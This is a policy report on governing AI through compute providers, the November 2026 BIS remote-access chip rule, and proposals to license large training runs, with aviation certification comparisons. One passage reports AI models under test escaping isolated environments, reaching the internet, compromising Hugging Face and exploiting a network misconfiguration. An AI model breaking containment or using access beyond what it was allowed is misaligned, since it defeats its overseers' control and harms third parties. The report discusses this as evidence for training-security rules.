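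Customers could try to disguise the pattern, and the paper lists robustness to evasion among its unsolved problems. Reinforcement learning after pre-training is also harder to distinguish from inference, because the model spends much of that phase producing answers for the software to score. The 2024 assessment covers large-scale pre-training and inference, so it does not show that a provider can recognise every kind of training.

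Providers cannot answer the two questions a safety regulator would care about most. A possible remedy is confidential computing, which runs a workload inside a protected part of the hardware that can issue a cryptographic proof of what ran there. A developer might then prove that it had carried out a required test without showing the provider its model. Heim and colleagues say this needs more research and development.

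### Why rented chips are easier to withdraw

Customers use rented chips through software that the provider controls. Once the provider decides to revoke a customer's access, it can stop the work with a few commands. Providers already close accounts this way. A provider could therefore stop a dangerous training run within hours, which an export authority cannot do once the seller has delivered the chips.

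A developer that is cut off by one provider may still be able to resume its training run with another, because developers save copies of a model at intervals during training and can keep one elsewhere. Cutting off a customer therefore works best when other providers have the same information and the same duty. It may also disrupt harmless services. According to Heim and colleagues, providers could not single out one model among a customer's workloads without seeing code or data, so they might have to suspend those services along with the dangerous model.

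### From customer identification to export control

The United States first tried to involve cloud providers through identity checks. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI led the Commerce Department to propose a know-your-customer rule in January 2024. The rule would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and tell the government when one of those customers trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the scheme to domestic customers, arguing that dangerous models could come from American developers too. The department had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

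Export law seemed to offer no substitute. In 2009 BIS advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. In October 2023 BIS restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not say whether a chip that a Chinese company rented was "for" that company. Many exporters assumed it was not. As a result, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips, partly to serve Chinese tenants and probably also because some of the chips went on to China.

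Congress considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control access to chips through cloud services. The bill had not become law by 18 November 2026 (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026), and by then BIS had issued a rule without it. WilmerHale doubts whether existing law authorises every part of that rule, because BIS apparently assumed it needed new powers when it lobbied for the bill. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the defence package before Congress in December, would also restrict remote access and might supply some of the missing authority.

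The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually credits the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

### The 12-million limit

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", as a recent executive order requires. Its central provision applies to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. These are called restricted companies below.

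An exporter needs a licence to send AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the combined total processing performance of all the chips concerned. According to National Law Review, it takes 758 H100s, each with a TPP of 15,832, to exceed the limit, but only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which fit into four server racks.

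The hardware formula for training compute gives an idea of what a tenant could do with that capacity. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s running for 90 days perform:

758 × 7,776,000 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10^25. The same chips would take almost 13 months to reach 10^25 and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The limit is therefore far below the size of a frontier cluster. A tenant just under it could still train modest models, refine larger ones published by others, or serve a finished model to many users.

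BIS chose to limit capacity, a rate, rather than the total computation a customer performs. A tenant can therefore keep 757 H100s for years without triggering the requirement, while one that takes 760 for a week can trigger it. The advantage is that a provider can apply the limit by counting chips, without estimating utilisation or deciding whether a workload counts as training.

### Linked sites, hidden owners and presumed knowledge

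Spreading chips over several data centres is an obvious way around a limit on each one. BIS therefore adds together "linked data centers", which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link them. This rule should catch a single operator that splits a cluster between two buildings, but it is less certain to catch a customer who rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers. If the customer used all 7,000 chips for one training run, the sites would arguably be linked, but each provider might see only its own share. The sites would not need to be linked if the customer used the chips for separate experiments or for inference.

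Companies could also disguise who the customer is. The data centre has to check whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control its customers, and BIS says this should stop companies from escaping the restrictions through spin-offs and restructuring. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule extends beyond ownership to cover a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to one.

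The exporter has to obtain the results of these checks and be able to show them to BIS, so a server supplier must know its customer's customers. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before shipping. Some operators may have difficulty complying even if they want to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to the necessary information about their customers.

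BIS claims authority over chips even after they have been bought and installed. If a data centre begins to provide restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and whoever makes it needs a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that suppliers must warn buyers of this in advance.

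Data centres that were serving restricted companies above the limit before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) finds it unclear what happens to an operator that has applied but has no licence by then. BIS will decide applications case by case but has not published the factors it will consider. Depending on how BIS uses that discretion, the rule could be a near-ban or little more than a register of large Chinese tenants.

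BIS also now maintains that its October 2023 control always covered data centres in which a restricted company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total compute. A small facility with one dominant Chinese tenant could therefore fall under this older control even if it stays below 12 million TPP. BIS advises companies that have broken the control to report themselves. National Law Review calls the interpretation retroactive, a reasonable complaint given what BIS told the industry in 2009 and 2014.

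### An exemption and an omission

No licence is necessary if the data centre provides computing power only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Under the definition WilmerHale quotes, companies must design and use the system exclusively to "rank, filter, or suggest" existing products or content, so software that generates new content does not qualify.

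This exemption depends on the type of workload a tenant runs, which providers are badly placed to check. A recommender system and a language model can run on the same chips, and Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider could not verify the details of a workload without access to code or data. Traffic patterns might expose a tenant that used its whole cluster to train a language model, but they would be much less useful if the tenant spent only a tenth of its time training one. In practice, BIS will depend heavily on what the tenant tells the provider.

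The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States. Its licence requirement applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, and National Law Review points out that a chip installed in an American data centre has never been exported. Under this rule, a Chinese company that loses its capacity in Malaysia could look for a provider in Virginia. Under the abandoned customer-identification rule, the government would at least have learned who the customer was. American providers can still cut off such a customer, and BIS might try to use other powers, but the new rule places more explicit duties on a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur than on one in Virginia.

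### Five countries, foreign foundries and the Diffusion Rule

Some chips that arrive in South-East Asia are then sent elsewhere. The rule therefore requires a licence for AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the user is. BIS will consider how well each country controls its own exports and how far it cooperates with American investigators. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

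Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt from this requirement if the supplier reports each month on what it shipped, to whom and for which end users. The 12-million limit still applies to them. The exemption makes it easier for Amazon or Microsoft to expand in Malaysia than for a local competitor. Under separate terms for the United Arab Emirates, most shipments need a licence, but BIS presumes that it will approve them.

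Chinese companies could also obtain computing power by designing their own AI chips and paying a foreign foundry to make them. BIS already presumed that certain advanced processors were controlled data-centre chips unless the foundry, or the company that packaged and tested the chip, could show otherwise. National Law Review (2026) reports that BIS has now removed two ways of rebutting the presumption when the designer or its parent is based in China, in certain other countries of concern or in one of the five newly added countries. In these cases BIS must generally have approved or authorised the designer. A separate provision requires a licence for a foundry or packaging company to ship a controlled chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in Israel, who can't qualify as authorised and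 so need individual approval.

BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced. The rule would have required a licence to export AI chips anywhere, with exceptions for close allies and small orders, and capped the number many other countries could receive. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a single authorisation for trusted operators, who would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. The repeal also removed the rule's control on exports of the parameters of the most advanced unpublished models.

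The new rule is narrower in most respects, because it mainly governs who uses the chips and lets most countries buy as many as they like for other customers. But it can be stricter on the size of individual arrangements. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit.

### How compute providers rate on the four properties

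| Property | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | High for frontier clusters, medium at 12 million TPP | Few firms can host a frontier run, but many can rent out 758 H100s |
| Excludability | High at one provider, medium overall | A provider can close an account, but the customer may find another |
| Quantifiability | High for chips and time, low for purpose | Providers meter use but do not read code or data |
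| Detectability | High for the provider, medium for the authority | The provider sees each large account, but a front company can hide the user |

The rating for concentration depends on what a government is trying to find. South Dakota Legislature's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), a briefing for state lawmakers, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft control most of the world's hyperscale data-centre infrastructure. The International Energy Agency uses "hyperscale" only for facilities that draw at least 100 megawatts. At the power use per chip of the Amazon cluster described by Sastry and colleagues, 758 H100s draw about one megawatt. A data centre a hundredth of the size of a hyperscale one can therefore exceed the BIS limit, and there are far more operators of that size to supervise. The briefing's claim also covers all kinds of computing, and Meta mostly uses its data centres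 itself, so the claim is only a rough guide to who rents out AI chips.

A government can usually give orders only to a provider with its headquarters or a data centre on its territory. The United States has the advantage on headquarters. Heim and colleagues name the three biggest clouds and six other technology companies as notable hyperscalers, and all of them are based in the United States or China. South-East Asian countries have data centres, but the largest operators there have foreign parent companies. A country with neither headquarters nor data centres must rely on another government's supervision, even if its citizens use the resulting models heavily.

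BIS has partly avoided this limitation by attaching its conditions to the chip. It can claim authority over a Malaysian operator with no American owner, office or customers, because the operator's processors were made with American technology. Oversight through foreign providers is in this sense an extension of chip control, and it will reach them only as long as they need American chips.

### What customers stand to lose

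Critics object that providers would become informers on their own customers. Heim and colleagues accept that some proposals may be too broad and that governments could misuse them. They reply that their scheme concerns a few companies that spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on computing, and that data-protection law is mainly meant to protect individuals. Providers already hold most of the information involved for billing.

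That answer works well for personal privacy but less well for commercial secrets. A competitor can learn a great deal from the size and timing of a training run, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google all develop models of their own. A developer that rents from one of them already has to trust it with this information. With more checks, more employees would see the information and more copies of it would exist. Under the November rule, the company that sells the servers now also has to collect evidence about the data centre's customers. Regulators could limit this disclosure by having the data centre confirm to the supplier only that no customer exceeds the limit, and give the names only to BIS. But BIS expects the supplier to hold enough detail to justify its decision, and a nervous supplier will ask for more than the minimum.

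### Whether business would move elsewhere

A customer that wants to avoid American checks can look for a provider outside American jurisdiction. Heim and colleagues therefore say that their whole scheme depends on several governments adopting it together. Otherwise, providers that run the checks would lose customers to those that don't, and authorities would be unable to monitor the developers that concern them most.

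Even without such an agreement, the November rule makes it harder for developers to escape oversight by switching providers. A developer cannot avoid the rule by moving from Singapore to Kazakhstan if the new provider also uses Nvidia chips. It would have to find a provider that uses Chinese chips, is willing to break the rule, or is unknown to BIS. Chinese chips are still a poor substitute for frontier training, so the threat to leave is less credible than it would be for ordinary cloud services. The risk that developers will leave grows as those chips improve. Foreign companies with no Chinese connections may also tire of having to prove this and start to prefer suppliers that do not require proof.

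### Developers that own their data centres

The most serious gap concerns the developers a safety regulator would most want to supervise. Google and Meta train their models in their own data centres, so no outside provider can check their reports or shut them off. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the most advanced AI research takes place at the largest cloud companies or in close partnership with them. They respond by defining a compute provider to include a company that supplies itself. Google's data-centre division would then have to keep records on Google's AI developers as if they were customers, and Google could not avoid the rules by describing the work as internal.

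This would close the legal loophole but not restore independent monitoring, because the people who keep the records and the people who train the model would have the same chief executive. The company would also gain nothing from reporting itself. Partnerships have a milder version of the problem. Microsoft has both invested in OpenAI and supplied it with computing power, as Amazon and Google have with Anthropic. A provider with billions of dollars invested in a customer has little incentive to halt that customer's largest training run.

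Chip sellers know how many processors each company has bought, and electricity suppliers know how much power its buildings draw. An authority could use these figures to notice if a developer owns far more capacity than it has reported. But it could not tell from them whether the developer had done one large training run, several small ones or a month of heavy inference. To find that out, it would have to send inspectors into the data centre or legally require the developer to disclose it.

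## The case for licensing training runs

Supporters of licensing would require developers to describe their plans and get permission before any training run above a set number of FLOP. The licensing authority could refuse, limit or later withdraw that permission.

A licence and a notification can involve the same paperwork, but a developer that has applied for a licence has to wait for the authority to reply, while one that has sent a notification can go ahead without a reply. Neither the United States nor the EU requires a licence to train a model, although the EU and California already attach duties to models above a training compute threshold.

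### Why permission would come before training

Liability works if victims can identify the manufacturer and money can repair the loss. If a model helps somebody release a pathogen, compensation can't help the people who died, and the damages could exceed everything the developer owns.

A finished model is also easy to copy. One with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Licensing training runs lets an authority require adequate security from the developer before there is a model to steal.

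Recent incidents suggest that waiting until release to regulate a model may be too late. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment in 2026, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) adds that an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration in September to get limited internet access, and that the company then paused some training. A rule that applied only at public release would not have covered these tests. The failures were in containment, so a training licence would have helped only if it had set conditions for how the developer contained its models.

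Refusing a licence before training also costs much less than blocking the release of a finished model. A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s needs 2.9 million chip-days, which would cost roughly $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A developer that has already spent this will press hard for permission to release the model, and an official who refuses will be writing off a valuable asset.

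Before training, nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Smaller versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, then performance jumped once training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. The article argues that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since an answer to a sum is either right or wrong. Either way, an official cannot work out a model's capabilities from the planned number of FLOP. An authority has the most power to prevent harm if it decides before training, but it also has the least evidence about the model then, so most licensing proposals add later checks.

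### What a developer would submit

No current proposal includes a complete application form, but together the proposals describe most of what one would contain. The developer would first declare the size of the run, calculated from either the hardware or the model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that one advantage of training compute is that a developer can estimate it in advance.

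The application would then cover security, including who can copy the parameters and whether the training systems can reach the internet. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, considers rules on training security the least controversial of the current ideas. OpenAI has described cutting off live internet access, adding several layers of isolation and using its strongest models to test those defences. A regulator could make similar measures a condition of the licence.

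*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal by the anti-superintelligence campaign group ControlAI, would require a risk assessment in which applicants explain how they will manage the risks of developing the model and deploying it for its intended use. Applicants would also need procedures for shutting down a system that posed an unacceptable risk.

Because the risk assessment is partly guesswork, the authority would want tests during the run. ControlAI wants the regulator to monitor development "proactively and iteratively" but does not set a timetable. One method is to test a saved copy of the model each time the cumulative compute doubles. In a 60-day run at constant speed, that could mean tests on days 15, 30 and 60. Half the computation would come after the day-30 test, so the authority might want more frequent tests towards the end. Tests of a half-trained model may also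 understate the danger, since refinement after pre-training can add a great deal of capability.

If a test went badly, the authority could require extra safeguards or stop the run. ControlAI would give an AI Security Board the power to order the shutdown of dangerous models. If the developer rented chips from a cloud provider, the provider could enforce the order. If the developer owned the chips, enforcement would depend on the developer complying voluntarily, at least until a court or the police became involved.

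### Three American proposals

ControlAI proposes three licences. A developer would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence if they operated above 10^17 FLOP/s. Companies building applications on a licensed model would need an application licence, for which they would declare the purpose and sector.

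The compute licence would affect far smaller operators than the training licence. Just 102 H100s, at 989 trillion operations per second each, exceed 10^17 FLOP/s. They fit in 13 standard eight-chip servers. At 40% utilisation, a data centre of that size would need about eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP. A low limit might catch a developer that spread a run over many small sites, but it would also require universities and small firms to get licences even if they could not train a covered model on their own. The limit on remote access in the November export rule is more than seven times as high.

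In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a testing programme in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. CongressDocket notes that the Energy Secretary could change this definition only with congressional approval. Developers would have to join the programme and hand over code, training data and parameters on request.

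The Senate bill stops short of a licensing scheme. It would forbid a developer to deploy a model without taking part in the programme and supplying the materials, but it would not let the Energy Department refuse a model that fails its tests. "Deployment" means giving access to somebody outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover internal use. The duty to take part could start before deployment, because the bill defines a developer to include anyone who takes steps to start a training run. Within 360 days, the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. The bill could therefore lead to licensing later, once officials had some test results to work from.

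Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much more drastic measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced it on 3 September 2026 (Sanders' Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and introduced it on 23 September. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

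After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The department would write rules requiring companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The charter is therefore a licence for the company, and the final approval is a licence to release a model. Whether officials would have to approve each training plan or only receive it seems to depend on rules the department has yet to write.

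The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, whatever the size of the training run. The sponsors' one-page summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems that could disempower humanity. Stan describes a narrower test, under which a system must beat humans in most domains or tasks. A system that only equals human performance would therefore be illegal under the summary's definition but might be legal under the test Stan describes.

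| | ControlAI | Hawley–Blumenthal | Sanders–Casar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Authority | Independent commission | Energy Department | New cabinet department |
| Permission to train? | Yes | No | Company needs a charter and must submit plans |
| Condition for release | Application licence | Participation in testing | Approval of the model |
| Penalty | None specified | At least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison, dissolution of the company |
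| Form | Policy paper | Senate bill | Bill in Congress |

The November 2026 elections have not settled the fate of either bill. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes the Sanders–Casar bill as still in committee, and Hawley's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025. If Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. ControlAI's plan has no such deadline because it is not a bill. The three measures that Senator Scott agreed to add to the December defence package concern chips and remote access, not permission to train. Lorica, writing a day before the elections, thought a Democratic majority in either chamber would give such proposals a more serious hearing, but that they might still struggle to become law.

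### Thresholds in existing law

All three proposals use a FLOP threshold to determine which developers they cover. Legislators have found it hard to define dangerous systems in words. Lorica, for example, asks whether a ban on AI that improves itself would apply to a developer that uses a coding agent to fix its training software. A threshold avoids such disputes, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore recommends using thresholds as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, with a procedure for updating them. In a licensing scheme, developers above the threshold would have to apply for permission, which would depend on tests and security measures.

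President Biden's October 2023 executive order, since revoked, was the first government measure to use a computing-power threshold for AI training. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not to obtain permission. California's legislature passed a bill with a similar threshold, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The laws that followed require notices and safety documents.

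| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Does the developer need permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | No |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish safety information, report critical incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish safety information, report incidents | No |
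| China's rules on generative AI | None | Security assessment and filing before offering certain services to the public | In practice, often yes, for release |

The EU's notification duty comes closest to applying before training. A developer has to tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will reach it. Since developers plan large runs in advance, many should know before they start. The Commission cannot delay the start of a run, but like a licensing authority it can demand information, impose fines and, if necessary, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

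SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, whereas the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would set a minimum fine of $1 million per day.

China requires a company to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials can delay the launch by asking for changes, so the filing often works like a licence. But the rules exempt research and internal use that offers no service to the public. A Chinese developer can therefore train a very large model without filing under these rules, but may need clearance to launch a much smaller chatbot.

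### Release restrictions without a licensing law

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The government also restricted releases of frontier models that year, though Congress had passed no law requiring a licence. Dean Ball, a former Trump White House AI adviser, objected that this amounted to licensing without rules.

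Ball's criticism is a reason to doubt that developers in a country without a licensing law are free to release what they like. A company that depends on government contracts, export approvals or official goodwill may find it hard to ignore a request to hold back a model. Without a statute, the company cannot look up the threshold or the standard it has to meet, officials have no deadline for a decision, and there is no obvious way to appeal. Competitors cannot tell whether officials are treating everyone alike.

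Supporters of licensing can argue that a statute would at least make these decisions predictable. Opponents can reply that officials who already exceed or stretch their powers would use a licensing law more aggressively. Who is right depends on how the law is written. A fixed deadline, published reasons and a right of appeal would limit officials' discretion, whereas a law that only told a department to approve "safe" models would give a legal basis to what officials already do. Informal restrictions have the same timing problem as China's filing rules, because they take effect after the developer has trained the model and possibly used it internally for months.

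### How the training run rates on the four properties

| Property | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | High at 10^26 FLOP, medium at 10^25 | Few developers can afford the larger run, but 10,000 H100s can complete the smaller one in about a month |
| Excludability | Medium | An authority can punish a developer under its jurisdiction, but needs the chips' owner to stop a run |
| Quantifiability | High for the developer, medium for the authority | The formulas are simple, but the developer supplies the figures |
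| Detectability | Low without help from a provider or an insider | A run looks much like other heavy use of the same data centre |

The computation used in a training run can be counted, but developers largely report the count themselves. Suppose a developer plans to use 50,000 H100s for 60 days. At 40% utilisation, the run comes to about 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold. If the developer declares 38% utilisation instead, the total falls to about 0.97 × 10^26 FLOP, and the developer no longer has to take part. An official who knew only the number of chips and the dates could not tell which utilisation figure was correct. The two totals differ by about 5%, well within the 30% error that the European Commission permits.

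An authority could reduce the problem by requiring developers to notify it if they expected to come within, say, 30% of the threshold. It could also inspect the training logs afterwards, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists the ability to verify compute after training as an advantage of a threshold. Inspections would discourage false declarations by developers who expected them, but would not find a developer that had never applied for a licence.

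Developers could also split a training run to stay under a threshold. A company might stop at 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, rename the model and resume training. EU law deals with this by adding up all the compute that contributes to a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that under California's vetoed bill, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have counted as a new covered model. Such rules close the legal gap, but the authority must know a model's history to apply them, and it again depends mostly on the developer for that information.

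When violations are hard to discover, penalties have to be severe enough to deter them anyway. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion earns about $27 million a day, so the minimum fine in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would take less than 4% of that. Judges could impose more, but a company in a close race might be willing to pay the minimum. Executives are less likely to risk prison. The Sanders–Casar bill would apply criminal penalties to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who break the law recklessly, and Tom's Guide reports that companies could also forfeit intellectual property and other assets. However, the threat of prison could make employees reluctant to report mistakes they had taken part in.

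### Whether licensing would protect the largest developers

A licensing scheme could make it harder to compete with established companies, which already have lawyers, safety teams and contacts in government. Applying would also cost a small developer almost as much as a large one. If an application cost $5 million in staff time, testing and legal advice, it would add less than 4% to the cost of renting chips for a 10^26 run, but about 36% for a 10^25 run.

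A high threshold is therefore the simplest way to protect newcomers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that thresholds can spare small companies, universities and individual researchers, because only well-funded developers can afford runs above them. This argument is more convincing at 10^26 FLOP than at 10^25, and it weakens for any fixed threshold as computation gets cheaper.

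The regulator's funding could create another form of dependence. ControlAI suggests charging fees to regulated companies, as the US Food and Drug Administration does. With so few frontier developers, three or four applicants might supply most of the budget. Lorica recalls a similar problem before the financial crisis, when banks paid the credit rating agencies that rated their securities and many bad mortgage investments received top grades. The comparison only partly fits ControlAI's proposal because developers, unlike those banks, could not take their business to another authority. But it applies directly to proposals that would let developers hire private testing firms.

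Politicians could also use licensing to reward friendly companies. A column in Blaze Media's *Bern notice* warns that a cabinet department with power over which AI systems may proceed would invite politicisation. ControlAI's commission would be less exposed, because its members would serve staggered terms and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. The Sanders–Casar department would answer to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss, so a president could more easily use it to favour or punish a developer.

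### Whether regulators know enough

Officials need to understand a training plan to decide whether it is safe, and people with that expertise can usually earn far more at an AI developer. Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough of them. Blaze Media points to the losses of the US Postal Service and Amtrak as evidence of poor federal management, but concedes that running a railway is very different from regulating AI.

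ControlAI proposes building expertise inside the regulator and adding a scientific advisory group from leading universities. The government could also use outside evaluators. According to Lorica, Anthropic has begun giving researchers from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. He would like testing organisations to resemble Underwriters Laboratories, the American body known for product safety standards, with independent criteria and long experience of how products fail. Officials would then need to know enough to judge a test report, which is less demanding than running every test themselves.

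The shortage of experts matters most for the Sanders–Casar bill, because the pause would last until the department was fully staffed, and companies could not shorten it by being careful. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a slow start at the Energy Department would mainly delay the collection of evidence. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Until a government knows what a safe training plan looks like, compulsory testing is easier to justify than licensing every run. However, a dangerous model trained during the testing period would not need anyone's approval.

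### Whether rivals abroad would overtake

One of the main arguments against sweeping restrictions has been that American licensing would slow American developers while those in China carried on, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports. Sanders replied by citing Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. His bill would make export controls and international agreements against superintelligence official American policy. Roll Call notes that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause unless there is an agreement first.

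An agreement on licensing looks distant. In early September 2026, all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against new AI-specific regulators, according to the news site Forkast. The principles are not binding, but they suggest that few governments were then preparing to set up a common licensing system.

How much a country loses by acting alone depends on the length of the delay. If American developers are six months ahead, they keep most of their lead even if an authority takes 30 days to approve a run. They can reduce the delay further by applying while still installing chips and preparing data. An open-ended pause could use up the whole six months before the department issued its first charter. Critics who worry about China therefore have a much better case against the Sanders–Casar pause than against a licence with a fixed deadline.

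Export controls could also allow more time for licensing at home by slowing foreign developers. A licensing law might apply directly to some of them. The prohibition in the Senate bill covers anyone who deploys an advanced system in American interstate or foreign commerce, so a foreign company would have to join the testing programme before selling its model to American customers. It would have no such reason to cooperate if it trained the model only for its own government.

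## What aircraft, rocket and nuclear licensing show about licensing a training run

Proposals to license training runs borrow from industries in which companies already need permission to do dangerous things. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) procedure for approving new aircraft. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares permission for a training run with permission for a rocket launch. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses nuclear reactors as an example of how to prevent accidents. Regulators in all three industries can measure things that an AI regulator cannot yet measure, so how much of each procedure can be applied to training runs depends on which parts need those measurements.

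### Three approvals for an aircraft

A manufacturer needs a type certificate for the design of an aircraft and a production certificate to build copies of it. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Prototypes fly under experimental certificates long before the FAA approves the design. These certificates let test pilots fly the aircraft but prohibit carrying paying passengers.

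Early in the process, the manufacturer and the FAA agree on a "certification basis", the list of requirements the design must meet. Many of these are measurable. For example, Salvador quotes a requirement that twin-engine aircraft have an available climb gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet above the take-off surface, which a test crew can check.

For systems such as flight controls, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) limits how likely each possible failure can be, based on how bad its consequences would be.

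| Severity of failure | Typical consequence | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

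The last figure comes from the Concorde programme in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faulty systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the total equally:

10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The inputs were rough, but the FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed with it have proved acceptably safe in service.

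Nobody can confirm such a number by flying, because one aircraft would need about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate it from the measured failure rates of parts. If each of three flight computers fails once in 1,000 hours, all three should fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The calculation is wrong if one cause, such as a fire or a shared software error, can disable all three. The FAA therefore rejects designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, and it does not accept the number alone as proof of safety.

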